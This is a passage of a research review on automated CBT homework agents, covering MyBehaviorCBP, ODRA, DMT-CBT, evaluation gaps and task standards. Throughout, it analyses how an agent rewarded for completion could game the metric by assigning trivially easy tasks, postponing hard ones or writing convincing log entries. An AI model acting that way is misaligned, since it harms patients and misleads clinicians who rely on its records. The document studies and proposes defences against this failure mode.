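The designers chose this preference deliberately. The app was based on MyBehavior, a weight-loss app with a similar bandit whose reward was calories burned. MyBehaviorCBP ranks a walk above a gym session of equal length, while MyBehavior did the opposite. Rabbi and colleagues reasoned that people who fear movement are more likely to act on suggestions that look familiar and light, and that past experience with similar activities would give them confidence. They wanted people to reach a modest target regularly rather than exercise as much as possible.

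### How the app responds to a refusal

People could not argue with MyBehaviorCBP's suggestions, but they could ignore them. An ignored suggestion gets no reward that day, which lowers its average. The next day, the app fills 80% of its list with the suggestions with the highest averages and picks the other 20% at random from the rest. A harder activity can get back onto the list by chance, but it needs a high average to stay there. With the figures above, a person would have to spend twice as long at the gym as on a walk for both to earn the same reward.

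The app also limits the whole list to 60 minutes, adding up the average time the person has spent on each activity so far. The limit guards against overdoing it, and Rabbi and colleagues suggest that a physiotherapist could lower it, even to zero, when someone needs rest. But the app sets no minimum for effort, and because the limit counts only minutes, a gentle walk uses up as much of it as a gym session of the same length.

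The app uses the same averages to set goals, showing the person's average daily minutes as the amount to do for each suggestion. The formula divides by all the days so far, so someone who walks for 20 minutes every other day has an average of 10, and a week without walking would lower it further. The app was meant to suggest small changes to what people already did, and one participant remembered being told to walk slightly farther, but the published rules contain no schedule for raising the goal as a person becomes fitter or less afraid.

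### What the pilot measured

Ten people aged 31 to 60 tried the app for five weeks. They received no suggestions in the first week. For the next two weeks, they got seven generic suggestions a day, drawn at random from a fitness expert's list, and for the last two weeks they got the app's own. The table compares the app's suggestions with the generic ones.

| Measure | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
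|---|---|---|
| Suggestions followed per day | +0.46 | 0.2 to 0.7 |
| Suggestions people wanted to follow per day | −0.2 | −0.5 to −0.1 |
| Minutes of walking per day | +4.9 | 0.8 to 8.9 |
| Minutes of other exercise per day | +9.5 | −6.3 to 21.8 |
| Pain, from 0 to 10 | −0.19 | −0.5 to 0.14 |

People followed about one more suggestion every two days, although they wanted to follow slightly fewer. They also walked more, so in this case the easier suggestions seem to have produced some of the movement the app was meant to encourage. The differences in other exercise and pain were not statistically significant.

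The comparison is weak because the generic suggestions always came first. People may have walked more in the last two weeks because of the weather, or because they had got used to the study. Rabbi and colleagues found no significant effect of the day of the study, but ten people are too few to rule one out. The generic list also included suggestions that some people could not follow, such as cycling for a participant who had no practical way to do it. The pilot therefore cannot separate the effect of ease from those of familiarity and feasibility.

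The third step of the check gives a mixed result. If the app had made its suggestions even easier, people would probably have followed more of them and rated them easier still, and the pilot counted both as signs of success. Easier suggestions would not automatically have increased walking time or reduced pain, but only pain was independent of the reward, which included minutes of walking. The pilot did not measure fear of movement, the obstacle the app was designed to deal with, and Rabbi and colleagues left a questionnaire on disability from back pain for later studies.

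MyBehaviorCBP shows that a bandit with a preference for easy tasks can work as intended with real people, at least for two weeks. The designers wanted light activity and got it, so this is not an example of reward hacking. The sitting problem would have been reward hacking if they had not caught it before release.

### Less demanding offers until the patient agrees

Rodriguez-Juan, Arnaout and colleagues (2026), in *ODRA*, describe a system that writes complete CBT sessions for training other models. One language model plays the therapist and another plays a patient, whose resistance to therapy rises and falls during the session. Homework is the fourth of the session's five stages.

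In the homework stage, the therapist model proposes tasks and checks whether the patient has agreed to them. If not, it proposes easier versions of the original tasks, and repeats this until the patient agrees. If there is still no agreement after five turns, the session moves on. Licensed experts on the project approved these limits, which are meant to keep sessions from getting stuck.

The paper doesn't specify a minimum difficulty for homework tasks. The therapist's general instructions ask for concrete, achievable tasks during the homework stage but set no minimum. The detailed homework prompts are in a separate code repository and could set one, so a reviewer would need to check them before concluding that the system has no minimum.

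Such a rule can make homework too easy even without any reward or learning. Suppose the second, more fearful patient in the invented example is as likely to accept each level as to complete it, with probabilities from .02 at level 5 to .90 at level 1. An agent that starts at level 5, moves down one level after each refusal and stops after five offers reaches an agreement 98% of the time. The patient accepts level 2, the best level for them, in 40% of negotiations, but in 19% they accept level 1, which is looking at a photo of a dog.

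With a floor at level 2, about 22% of negotiations would end without an agreement and go to a clinician, which would take up clinicians' time. But if a report counted only agreements, the version without a floor would look clearly better, with 98% of negotiations ending in agreement compared with 78%.

The rule also assumes that patients refuse tasks for being too demanding, but one of the paper's sample sessions suggests they can have other reasons. The patient no longer enjoys comic books and sees no point in talking about it. The therapist model asks the patient to spend one minute after the conversation noticing whether their frustration changes. The patient refuses and asks for something real to try. Later, the model offers two other tasks: holding an old favourite comic, without reading it, and noticing how it feels, or sitting somewhere else for five minutes and noticing something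 new. The patient calls this a waste of time and wants to stop.

Rodriguez-Juan and colleagues do not say which stage these offers come from, so they may not be homework. The patient is a language model instructed to reject suggestions when its resistance is high, so its refusal is weak evidence of how a person would react. The offers are still evidence about the therapist model, which wrote them. Reading a comic would have been close to behavioural activation, but holding one without reading it leaves out the part the patient used to enjoy. After the patient complained that the tasks were pointless, the model made them smaller.

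A better rule would require finding out why the patient refused before changing anything. If the task is too frightening, an easier version may help. If it seems pointless, the therapist can explain its purpose or choose a more relevant one, and if the patient has no time, the two can agree on another day. Anxious patients need particular care because their main problem is often avoidance, and they may learn to refuse if every refusal brings an easier task.

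No part of ODRA learns from whether the patient agrees, so ODRA is not evidence that a reward caused these concessions. The pattern could still spread, because the sessions are meant to train other models. Rodriguez-Juan and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) two smaller models to imitate the therapist's replies in these sessions, and they expect the limits on each stage to help such models absorb expert decisions. A model trained this way could also learn to lower demands after a refusal, but the paper does not test whether this happened.

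### An instruction to keep homework low-threshold

*DMT-CBT* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that simulates a six-session treatment and keeps a record of the homework from one session to the next. Its library contains 383 activities, and the largest group, with 128, is for spare time. To assign homework, the system searches the library for activities that match the client's current state and latest reply. A language model then picks one and rewrites it for the therapist model to use.

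This model is prompted to produce a "low-threshold" assignment that the client can carry out. The assignment should include a concrete activity, how often to do it, a simpler version in case it feels too hard, and an instruction for the client to record their thoughts while doing it.

Each of these instructions is reasonable. A low threshold can simply mean that a task is easy to start, and recording thoughts keeps some therapeutic content in an otherwise ordinary activity. *Gamification of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Homework* lists difficult tasks among the obstacles to doing homework for depression, along with low motivation and patients' doubts that they can finish. A designer who has read this literature would naturally ask for manageable tasks.

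The paper gives only one homework prompt for the whole treatment, so a client in the fifth session still gets a low-threshold task, just like a client who has just started. Tang and Kreindler recommended starting with simple tasks, but they also wanted apps to track the patient's progress and adjust the difficulty to it, which nobody had tested at the time. The *DMT-CBT* prompt includes the simple tasks but not the adjustment.

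Adding the second half might not take much work, because the activities in the library are already labeled by difficulty and by the stages of treatment they suit. But the homework prompt sets no target for difficulty, and the search ranks activities by how closely they match the client's situation. A developer could use the existing labels to set a minimum difficulty or raise it over time, once a clinician had checked the labels.

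Another prompt sets the criteria for completing a stage of the conversation. The homework stage is complete once the client says they are willing to try, even if they still have concerns. It may also count as complete if the client keeps resisting or refuses to answer. This is a sensible way to keep a simulated session from going in circles, but it would make a bad reward because "complete" can describe a client who agreed to the homework or one who rejected it. Anyone who reuses such a label to train an agent should first check how the system assigns it.

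Liu and colleagues also discuss a session that went wrong. The client is willing to try deep breathing and writing things down, but is afraid of not doing them properly. The therapist model responds with reassurance and a goodbye. Liu and colleagues argue that it should have returned to the homework, found out what the obstacle was, or worked with the client to change the task. ODRA's published rule doesn't include asking about the obstacle, which here might have shown that the client needed a clearer explanation rather than an easier exercise.

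DMT-CBT's preference for easy homework comes from a written instruction. The developers trained the homework model to imitate examples from their own simulations and did not reward it when clients completed homework. The system therefore shows that a single adjective in an instruction can build in this preference, but it does not show that rewarding completion would produce it.

### What the scores leave out

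Both *ODRA* and *DMT-CBT* report six scores from the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, which assesses how well a therapist delivers CBT. Three cover the general skills of understanding the client, relating to them well and working together. The other three cover helping clients reach their own conclusions, focusing on the most relevant thoughts and behaviours, and following a suitable strategy. In both, a language model gives the scores.

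None of the six items covers homework. *CCD-CBT* explains that the full scale has a homework item, but that project also dropped it and kept the six items it considered reliably observable in written conversations. This reason would make sense for whether a client did the homework, but the assignment itself is in the text, where a judge can read it as easily as anything else the therapist says.

Results in *CCD-CBT* suggest that the six scores depend little on homework. The paper reports that 3,212 (67.5%) of the 4,760 dialogues in PsyDTCorpus, an earlier collection of artificial counselling dialogues, contain no homework assignment. It also compares scores for 150 random dialogues from PsyDTCorpus with scores for 150 from its own collection, which it says includes explicit homework planning. The new collection scored higher on five of the six items and the same on the other, but the largest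 difference, for strategy, was only 0.26 points. The two collections differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of homework. Still, if leaving homework out of two-thirds of dialogues lowers the scores so little, assigning homework that is merely too easy may not affect them at all.

*ODRA* does better in its second evaluation, where three psychologists ranked sessions from ODRA and two other systems without knowing which system produced each session. One of their thirteen criteria was whether the homework was actionable, relevant to the patient's daily life and agreed on with the patient. ODRA came first, with an average rank of 1.06, against 2.38 and 2.56 for the others.

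This is good evidence that ODRA assigns better homework than those two systems by these criteria. But the criteria do not measure whether the task is demanding enough. A very small task is usually actionable and easy to agree on, and it can be relevant too. Ranking three assignments also cannot show whether the best one was good enough. And because ODRA simulates only one session, no patient reports back on the homework.

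*DMT-CBT* scores homework in two other ways. The first is the homework's similarity to a reference assignment, which averages 0.833. The references come from the project's own simulations, so a high score means the trained model reproduces the kind of homework the system already assigned. If those assignments were too easy, a model that copied them would score higher than one that proposed more useful homework.

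The second is a test of 600 replies in which the therapist needed to remember the previous session. Two language models rated how well each reply followed up on earlier homework or plans, on a scale from 1 to 5. With the system's memory, the two judges' average ratings were 4.00 and 4.40, compared with 2.42 and 1.88 without any memory. Following up is an important part of CBT, but these ratings don't show whether the homework was too easy, because a therapist can follow up perfectly on a trivial task. The two licensed professionals who compared *DMT-CBT* with other systems rated helpfulness, coherence, empathy and guidance, but didn't rate homework separately.

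A team can easily test a set of scores for this gap by replacing each homework assignment in some finished sessions with a one-minute version, leaving everything else unchanged, and scoring the sessions again. If the scores stay the same, they cannot detect homework that is too easy.

### When scores also decide what a model learns

A gap in the evaluation matters more when its scores also select the training data. Liu and colleagues removed the 3.89% of generated sessions that scored 3 or lower on any of the six items. This filter could catch sessions in which the therapist misunderstood the client, but none of the items checked for pointless homework.

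*MACBT* also trained its model on preferences. It generated four replies for each situation and scored them for comprehensiveness, professionalism, authenticity and safety. It then trained the model to favour the highest-scoring reply over the lowest-scoring one, using 1,347 such pairs. None of the four criteria rewards completion, ease or suitable difficulty, but a judge who considered a gentle exposure safer than a hard one could push the model towards gentle exposures. A reviewer can check for this by comparing the difficulty of the homework in the chosen and rejected replies.

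Reward models, which score replies so that another model can learn from the scores, need the same check. *PRMB* (2026) tests how often reward models agree with existing preferences about which replies in CBT conversations are better. Homework assignments were among the categories where the leading reward models did best, with an average accuracy above 76%. That result could encourage a developer to train a homework agent with one of them. However, if the people or programs that supplied the preferences tended to choose short, comfortable assignments, a more accurate reward model would more consistently give those assignments higher scores.

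### Direct evidence from deployed agents

A limited search of the medical database PubMed and research preprints since June 2025 found no well-documented case of a deployed CBT agent that learned to assign easier homework because its developers rewarded completion. The search did not cover news reports, company documents or the wider web, so such a case may exist.

Automated systems already guide people through CBT homework outside the laboratory. *A Deployable Architecture for Robot-Mediated Tasks (DART)* (2026) describes a robot designed to guide university students with elevated anxiety through written reflection, skills practice and other exercises on their own. The students took it home for six weeks. A deployment like this could provide the missing evidence, but only if its developers reported what they optimised and which exercises the system chose.

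No case of this problem is known, but that is weak evidence that it is rare. Few published CBT systems learn from what patients do between sessions, and nobody would notice tasks getting easier unless those systems recorded how difficult each one was. Of the three systems examined here, MyBehaviorCBP comes closest. It learned from real people and favoured easy activities, but its designers intended this, and it did not assign CBT homework.

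A convincing study would compare an agent rewarded for completion with one rewarded differently, in similar patients. Clinicians who did not know which agent had assigned a task would rate its difficulty and therapeutic content. Completion records alone could not show whether rewarding completion had led to easier tasks.

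## Telling a useful simplification from a task with no therapeutic value

Good therapists often simplify homework, so clinicians who rate an agent's homework cannot mark down every easy task. A patient who has missed the same task twice may need a smaller one, and an agent that never offered one would lose patients it could have helped. But a useful simplification and a task with no therapeutic value can raise the completion rate by the same amount, so raters need other information to tell them apart.

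### Reasons to make homework easier

Success at a manageable task can build confidence. Nikolaos Kazantzis, writing in 2021 for the Beck Institute, which trains CBT therapists, notes that anxious patients often predict they won't manage their homework and depressed patients tend to overlook what they have achieved. An early success gives both some evidence against those beliefs. Kazantzis also wants therapists to judge effort against the obstacles a patient faces. A patient whose head injury affects memory and swallowing has done well to take a daily medicine on six days out of seven, even if another patient's record looks better.

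This is clinical advice, not the result of a trial that compared easy first tasks with hard ones. It also has a limit, since Kazantzis wants therapists to help patients tolerate the discomfort of homework, not remove it. A completion reward would not account for this limit.

Short treatments can work too. A single-session intervention is designed so that one sitting may help even if the patient never returns. Many patients don't return, at least to apps. *Bridging the gap*, a paper on such treatments for young Australians, reports a median retention rate of 4% for therapeutic apps after 15 days. Ball, Meiser-Stedman and colleagues (2026), in *Self-administered single-session interventions for mental health in young people*, found 25 randomised trials of such interventions, with 5,628 participants. *Community-based models of care for adolescent and adult depression*, a review of care in Africa,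 found ten studies that measured the effect of a single session on mental health or substance use. Eight reported a statistically significant improvement, although that count does not show how large the improvements were.

A trial with earthquake survivors is more informative for designing homework. *Psychological interventions for adult earthquake-related post-traumatic stress disorder* describes how Başoğlu and colleagues used a single session to teach survivors to carry out exposure by themselves. After treatment, the treated survivors' symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) were 0.94 standard deviations lower than those of people on a waiting list, a large effect, and their symptoms of depression were 0.55 standard deviations lower. Although the session was short, the task patients took home was still exposure.

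*When Attempts to Help Backfire* (Dunning, Khan and colleagues, 2025), a commentary on treatments for anxious young people, cites two trials that compared lighter treatments with fuller ones. In one, parents worked through a self-help book with their child, which helped more than a waiting list, an easy comparison to beat, but less than group CBT. In the other, pupils who received a brief version of exposure-based CBT became less anxious, but the trial could not show that the brief version was about as good as the standard one. The value of an easier task therefore depends on what the patient would otherwise do. Spending five minutes near a dog is a gain for a patient who would have stayed at home, but possibly a loss if the patient would have spent thirty minutes near it.

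The third argument for easing homework is that demanding tasks make patients drop out, but the evidence for this is weaker than many therapists assume, at least for exposure. Dunning and colleagues know of two trials that compared exposure-based CBT for anxious young people with a treatment containing less exposure or none, and neither found more dropout with exposure. In childhood OCD, exposure-based CBT has lower dropout than other treatments. But therapists delivered these treatments, usually working up to the harder tasks with patients who had come to trust them. More patients might drop out if an app assigned the same tasks on its own.

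High dropout is also a reason to assign the useful homework early. If only 4% of users remain after 15 days, an app that starts with three weeks of reading and breathing exercises will assign almost nobody an exposure. Dunning and colleagues make the same point about therapy in schools and clinics, where many families attend only a few sessions. An agent that expects patients to leave early should make the first exposure small rather than delay it.

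### When more homework goes with less improvement

The completion rate is a less useful guide when doing more of some kinds of homework doesn't help. That may have been the case in a trial described in *Grant Report on Anxiety-CBT* (Premo, Liu and colleagues, 2020). The researchers randomly assigned anxious children and teenagers, in a 2:1 ratio, to 12 weeks of CBT or of relaxation and mentorship training. The CBT group's homework was exposure and cognitive restructuring (examining and revising anxious thoughts). The other group practised relaxation and did other activities without exposure. Therapists rated how much of the homework each patient did and how much effort they put in.

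Patients who did more homework improved more in the CBT group, as measured by how much anxiety interfered with their lives, but improved less in the relaxation group. Premo and colleagues suggest that practising relaxation without exposure or cognitive restructuring may hold patients back.

The report gives a total of 51 patients but lists 37 in CBT and 17 in relaxation, which makes 54. If 37 is a misprint for 34, the total is right and the groups match the two-to-one assignment exactly, but nothing in the report confirms this. Either way, the relaxation group was very small. The report gives no correlation coefficients for this analysis, but with 17 people, even a correlation of −.50 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −.79 to −.03.

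The result may also have arisen because patients who were still very anxious practised relaxation more, since they needed it more. Randomisation can't rule this out, because the study randomised which treatment patients received, not how much homework they did. The therapists who rated the homework also knew which treatment they were giving and could see how each patient was doing. And because the CBT homework combined exposure with cognitive work, the study can't show which of them mattered.

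Randomisation does support comparing the two treatments as a whole. Dunning and colleagues cite results from this trial in which 57.3% of the exposure-based CBT group responded to treatment, compared with 19.2% of the relaxation group. This is good evidence that relaxation training is a much weaker treatment for these patients, but not that relaxation homework does harm.

The OCD trial described earlier, in which only later homework predicted improvement, is further evidence. Clinicians rated adherence from 0 to 6, and Pine and colleagues report an average of 4.15 for the early homework and 4.06 for the later homework, which was mostly exposures. Yet the correlation between adherence and symptoms at the end of treatment went from −.11 for early homework to −.36 for later homework (a negative correlation means that patients who did more had fewer symptoms). A designer who looked only at average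 adherence would have seen almost no difference between the two halves of treatment.

The timing of improvement is also consistent with this. *Differentiating the Course of Symptom Improvement Between Two Treatments* (2026) followed 56 anxious young people in two treatments that introduced exposure at different speeds. In both, the largest drop in parents' ratings of anxiety came after exposure began (effect sizes of 0.68 and 0.56). The young people's own ratings showed a similar pattern, but it was not statistically significant. Dunning and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 75 studies, in which treatments with more exposure had larger effects and treatments with more relaxation had smaller ones.

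Researchers know much less about which version of an exposure works best. *Optimising Exposure for Children and Adolescents with Anxiety, OCD and PTSD* reviewed 29 studies and found some support for homework and for discouraging avoidance, but no second study had replicated a significant finding with the same method. A designer can be fairly confident that replacing exposure with relaxation makes anxiety treatment worse. But clinicians usually have to guess whether five minutes of a particular exposure is worth half as much as ten, or nearly as much.

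### Therapists make exposure easier too

Human therapists also give patients less demanding treatment than the evidence supports. Researchers use the term "therapist drift" for leaving out an evidence-based treatment or departing significantly from the recommended way of delivering it. *Therapist Drift from CBT is Associated with Substance Use Among IPV Offenders* found that drift was common even in a research trial with people who had been violent to their partners, and that it was associated with poorer outcomes.

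Exposure exercises are especially vulnerable to being made too easy. *Exposure to exposure* (Kemp, Benito and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey of therapists who treat panic disorder by having patients bring on the bodily sensations they fear, such as breathlessness. About 40% of these therapists added controlled breathing, and 70% of those did so to make the exercise less unpleasant. Other therapists reassure the patient, choose a milder task or stop early. *Examining Community Clinicians Use of Imaginal Exposure with Childhood Anxiety Disorders* describes a questionnaire that also counts having patients imagine a feared situation instead of facing it as a way of making exposure easier.

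Therapists' beliefs predict much of this caution. *Therapist factors associated with intent to use exposure therapy* (Langthorne, Beard and Waller, 2023) reviewed 26 studies with 5,557 participants. Therapists who had trained in exposure or thought well of it were more likely to use it, while years of experience made no significant difference. Most of the studies were surveys of weak quality. One of them, *Assessing therapist reservations about exposure therapy* (Deacon, Farrell and colleagues, 2013), asked therapists how they would treat a hypothetical patient with OCD. Those who picked the easiest task on the patient's list scored 0.75 standard deviations higher on negative beliefs about exposure than those who picked a harder one.

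An experiment suggests that negative beliefs about exposure therapy make people deliver it more cautiously. Farrell, Deacon and colleagues (2013), in *Do negative beliefs about exposure therapy cause its suboptimal delivery?*, taught 53 people the basics of exposure, then gave them information meant to make it seem either safe and ethical or risky and hard to bear. Each participant then treated someone who was playing a patient. Those given the negative information drew up less ambitious lists of tasks, chose a less frightening task and tried harder to keep the patient's anxiety down. Because the patient was acting, the experiment cannot show how this caution would affect a real patient.

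Training can change these beliefs within hours. In *Enhancing Therapist Training in the Delivery of Exposure Therapy* (Kemp, Rosen and colleagues, 2026), 41 clinicians attended a four-hour workshop and then practised with a virtual patient on a screen or in a headset. They chose from ten tasks, from looking at a shoe to touching it to the face, and made the exposure harder or easier as the patient showed distress. Their negative beliefs fell after the workshop and fell again after the practice, by 0.46 standard deviations with the screen and 0.66 with the headset. All the clinicians practised, so the trial had no comparison group for the second drop. It also did not measure how they later treated real patients.

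It's often hard to tell whether a therapist who asks for less homework is drifting or using good judgement. For *The experiences of therapists providing cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT) for dissociative seizures* (2020), Wilkinson, Day and colleagues interviewed 12 therapists from CODES, a trial of CBT for seizures that can look like epilepsy but have a different cause. Seven said that patients varied in how they approached homework and how much they completed. One recalled a patient who kept coming back having tried only "a bit". The therapist didn't push, to avoid disheartening the patient, and worked on the patient's self-belief instead. That may have been right, or it may have let the patient keep avoiding the work, depending on what the therapist asked for in the following weeks, which we don't know from the interview. Another therapist described a patient who did the homework and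 still did not improve.

Kemp, Benito and colleagues explain drift much as CBT explains avoidance. Assigning a hard exposure makes the therapist anxious, and easing it brings relief, which makes the therapist more likely to ease the next one. A completion reward has a similar effect on an agent, though the agent feels no relief. In both cases, the easier task brings an immediate reward, whether or not the patient gets better.

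Drift complicates two of the safeguards discussed earlier. If clinicians' usual practice is already too cautious, an agent can match it and still assign homework that is too easy. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, which compares the agent with usual practice, would not count this as reward hacking. A model that learns from therapists' transcripts may also learn their caution along with their skill. Letting patients choose doesn't solve the problem either. *A guide for self-help guides* suggests that people using self-help drift for similar reasons and that exposure is the part they are most likely to avoid. It recommends checklists to help them follow the treatment.

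### Three questions to ask about an easier task

The evidence on brief treatment, relaxation and drift suggests three questions for any proposal to make homework easier. No trial has tested them as a set, so a clinic that adopts them should check whether its own clinicians reach similar answers.

Whether a simplified task is useful depends on what the patient must still face, decide or practise. An easier exposure is still useful if it tests the same fearful prediction, or a milder version of it, so the therapist needs to identify what the patient fears will happen. *Maximizing expectancy violation and exposure outcomes in patients with PTSD* describes a session in which the therapist explains how exposure can prove a fearful prediction wrong, then asks patients what they are most worried will happen. The therapist helps them make the answer specific, such as "I will suffocate", and rate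 how likely it is. They then design the exercise to test that prediction. For example, a patient who predicts being too distressed to function can try to complete a simple task.

Other kinds of homework have different essential parts. The teenager who dreads the maths test could list one decent mark instead of four in the thought record, but writing down only "I will fail" would leave out the weighing of evidence. In behavioural activation, a ten-minute walk with a friend can replace an hour's walk, but looking at photos of old walks can't.

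Coping techniques need more care because they can help a patient either face something or avoid it. Dunning and colleagues list four signs of avoidance: the technique keeps the patient from finding out whether the fear was justified, takes up too much attention, gets the credit for keeping the patient safe, or becomes excessive or rigid. In their example, a child who is anxious about schoolwork is coping if they take a short break to listen to music and then return to the work. The music has become avoidance if the child spends the evening searching for new songs or believes that studying is bearable only with music on.

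**Is there a planned return to the harder task?** The plan should name the harder task and specify when, or under what condition, the agent will assign it. "We'll build up to it" is too vague, because an agent rewarded for completion can postpone the harder task forever without breaking that promise. How to schedule increases in difficulty is a separate design problem, but an easier task without such a plan should go to a clinician.

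**Would a clinician who could not see the completion rate choose it?** The clinician needs to know what the patient has tried, what went wrong and what the treatment is for. A patient who has missed two assignments in a row may well need an easier one. The clinician should not see the agent's overall completion rate, its estimate of how likely the patient is to complete each version, or which version it recommends. This check can catch an easy task that passes the first two questions, such as one that tests the right fear and has a return date but repeats what the patient managed comfortably last week.

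Clinicians drift too, so the answer depends on which ones the clinic asks. Langthorne and colleagues' results suggest choosing reviewers who have training in exposure, not just years of practice. A clinic could also give its reviewers Deacon and colleagues' questionnaire, which measures negative beliefs about exposure. If reviewers with high scores approve many more easy tasks than the others, their approvals may reflect their own worries as much as the patients' needs.

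### Four versions of speaking in a meeting

Suppose a patient with social anxiety never speaks in her team's weekly meeting. She predicts that if she speaks, her mind will go blank and she will have to stop, most likely when someone asks her a question. Her homework is to give a three-minute update on her work and then take questions. She has missed it twice, and the agent is considering four replacements.

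| Version | Homework this week | What she still has to face | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortened | Give a one-minute update and take one question | Speaking, and a question she cannot prepare for | Acceptable, with a date for the full update |
| Broken into steps | Ask one prepared question; next week, make a comment; the week after, give the full update | Speaking now, unexpected questions in the third week | Acceptable if the agent keeps to the dates |
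| Replaced by breathing practice | Do ten minutes of slow breathing every evening | Nothing she fears | Not acceptable as a replacement |
| Replaced by reading | Read an article about social anxiety | Nothing she fears | Not acceptable as a replacement |

The shortened version passes the first question because her mind could go blank in one minute as easily as in three. If the agent had instead kept all three minutes and dropped the question from a colleague, the task would look just as demanding in a log but would leave out the moment she fears most. An agent cannot tell these two versions apart from task length alone; it also needs a record of what the patient predicts.

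Breaking the task into steps makes the first week much easier. Asking a prepared question tests only a small part of her prediction, so this version's value depends heavily on the later steps. If the agent is rewarded for completion and the later steps have no dates, it could have her ask one prepared question a week for the rest of treatment, and the record would show perfect completion. A clinician might approve the first prepared question and reject the fifth, even though the homework is identical.

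The breathing practice fails because she can do all of it without saying a word at work, even if she sets a date for the update. Breathing could still accompany the exposure. If she takes two slow breaths and then gives her update, she faces everything the original task required. The therapist should ask afterwards why she thinks it went well. If she says she would have gone blank without the breathing, she has learned less than she could have, and the next step might be to speak without it.

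Reading could be good homework in the first week, when she may not yet understand why anyone would ask her to do something so frightening. The clinic should then record it as preparation and count it separately from exposure in completion rates. After she has missed the meeting twice, an article is useful only if a misunderstanding stopped her, and even then it should come with a task to do in the meeting. If she missed the meetings for another reason, such as a medical appointment, none of the four versions is right, and the agent should offer the original task on another day.

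Before contacting a clinician, the agent can do part of this check itself by recording, for each easier task, the patient's prediction, the part of the original task that remains, and the date of the harder one. If any of these is missing, it should not assign the task without approval. Clinicians can review a random sample of the rest, using written criteria for what counts as completing each version. This review matters because an agent can learn to write convincing entries, and the patient will probably complete the reading and the breathing more often than either version that requires her to speak.

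## Setting task standards and judging partial attempts

A task standard is a written statement of what an exercise must contain and what counts as doing it. Clinicians need one for each exercise to review the homework an agent assigns. They need it even if there is a difficulty floor, because the floor limits what the agent can assign but not what can be logged as completed.

### Writing a standard

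A clinician can write a standard in six parts. The two standards below are for patients described earlier, the one who fears dogs and the teenager who dreads a maths test. No trial has tested this format, and the amounts are illustrative.

| Part | Exposure: standing near a dog | Thought record: the maths test |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Test the prediction "If I stay near the dog, it will bite me" | Practise weighing evidence for and against "I will fail" |
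| Required elements | Write down the prediction before starting; stand two metres from a calm dog on a lead; keep looking at the dog; afterwards, compare the prediction with what happened | Describe the situation, the thought and the response; give evidence on both sides; write a conclusion that takes account of both |
| Minimum amount | Thirty minutes without leaving, once this week | Two records this week, each with at least one checkable fact on each side |
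| Evidence to submit | The prediction, start and finish times, highest anxiety from 0 to 10, and a sentence about what happened | The two records |
| Adaptations the agent may offer | Another day, another calm dog, or sitting instead of standing | Speaking instead of typing, or writing in note form |
| Who may lower it | The treating clinician, before the attempt | The treating clinician, before the attempt |

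The clinician should write the purpose first, because it determines which elements are essential. The patient has to write down the prediction beforehand so that a chance encounter with a dog doesn't count. They also have to look at the dog, because otherwise they could spend the half hour two metres away looking at their phone. In the thought record, "I got 14 out of 20 in March" is a checkable fact, unlike "I'm fine at maths really". The agent may ask the teenager questions but must not suggest the evidence, or it could end up doing the homework itself.

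The list of adaptations lets the agent handle ordinary problems without waiting for a clinician. Any change not on the list, such as ten minutes instead of thirty, lowers the standard. A clinician who approves such a change should record the reason and the date when the original standard returns. Since clinicians also tend to make exposure too easy, the clinic should count how often each of them lowers a standard.

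Patients can stop an exercise whenever they want. Stopping affects whether they met the standard, but nobody should change the standard afterwards to fit what they did. Postponements should be counted separately, because otherwise an agent could protect its completion rate by postponing every task it expects the patient to miss.

### Tick boxes and three-point scales

The simplest record is a tick box. *Patients’ Outcome Expectations Matter in Psychological Interventions for Patients with Diabetes*, the diabetes trial that found no link between CBT homework and improvement in depression, used tick boxes. Patients received a form each week and ticked the exercises they had done each day, an average of 9.7 a week in CBT. For patients in the trial's other treatment, which was based on mindfulness, the researchers also calculated the share of assigned exercises done and the minutes spent meditating.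 Neither was a significant predictor. One possible reason is that almost everyone did at least one exercise a week, which may have been enough to help. Another is that a tick doesn't show how well the patient practised.

A three-point scale at least separates partial attempts from full ones. Albaum, Sellitto and colleagues (2023), in *Treatment Engagement as a Predictor of Therapy Outcome Following Cognitive Behaviour Therapy*, studied 60 autistic children in a ten-session programme on managing emotions. Therapists scored homework as 2 if it was complete, 1 if it was partly complete and 0 if the child had done none of it. The analysis used one early, one middle and one late session for each child. Because few children scored 0, the researchers grouped them with those who scored 1. Children who completed their homework improved no more than the others.

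We can learn little from this result about children who do no homework. The published percentages fit 58 ratings from the early sessions, with homework rated complete in 26, partial in 25 and not done in 7. The comparison was therefore mostly between full and partial homework, and Albaum and colleagues suggest that the difference in benefit may have been too small to notice.

The grouping also has a large effect on the completion rate, as these figures reconstructed from the study show.

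| Stage of treatment | Partial counted as not done | Partial counted as done |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 45% | 88% |
| Middle | 47% | 93% |
| Late | 59% | 85% |

Completion appears to rise during treatment when partial attempts are counted as not done, although the change was not statistically significant. If they are counted as done, completion ends slightly lower than it began. A developer could nearly double the early completion rate by counting partial attempts as done, without any change in what the children did.

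### Scales that rate quality

The Homework Rating Scale-II has separate items for how much homework patients did and how well they did it. Munro (2006), in *Client and Therapist Variability with Psychotherapy Homework*, lists its twelve items in five groups:

- **Beliefs:** whether the patient understood the reason for the task, found the instructions specific, helped to plan it and knew what to do.
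- **Situation:** whether obstacles got in the way.
- **Behaviour:** how much the patient did, and its quality, meaning how much they learned from it.
- **Consequences:** how difficult and how enjoyable the task was, and whether it gave the patient a sense of control over their problems.
- **Synthesis:** whether the task matched the goals of therapy and helped the patient make progress.

Munro studied how reliably independent observers could use the scale, but not whether its scores predicted improvement. The items are useful for finding out why homework went badly, but their total would make a poor reward. Patients may enjoy a breathing exercise much more than an exposure exercise, so rewarding an agent for the total would give it another reason to assign breathing exercises.

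The Patient Exposure and Response Prevention Adherence Scale (PEAS) is a narrower scale for OCD treatment, in which patients face what they fear and resist the compulsions that usually follow, such as washing or checking. Raters score its three items from 1 to 7 (Tjelle, Opstad and colleagues, 2021, *Treatment Adherence as Predictor of Outcome in Concentrated Exposure Treatment*).

| Item | Score of 1 | Score of 4 | Score of 7 |
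|---|---|---|---|
| Exposures attempted | None | 50% | All |
| Quality of the exposures | Refused | Good effort, but gave in to compulsions during or afterwards | Did all attempted exposures as assigned |
| Compulsions resisted | None | 50% | More than 90% |

The study followed 42 patients through a four-day treatment. Therapists and patients both used the scale, and the average of their ratings correlated at −.54 with OCD symptoms three months later. The correlation held after the researchers controlled for age, sex and symptoms before treatment.

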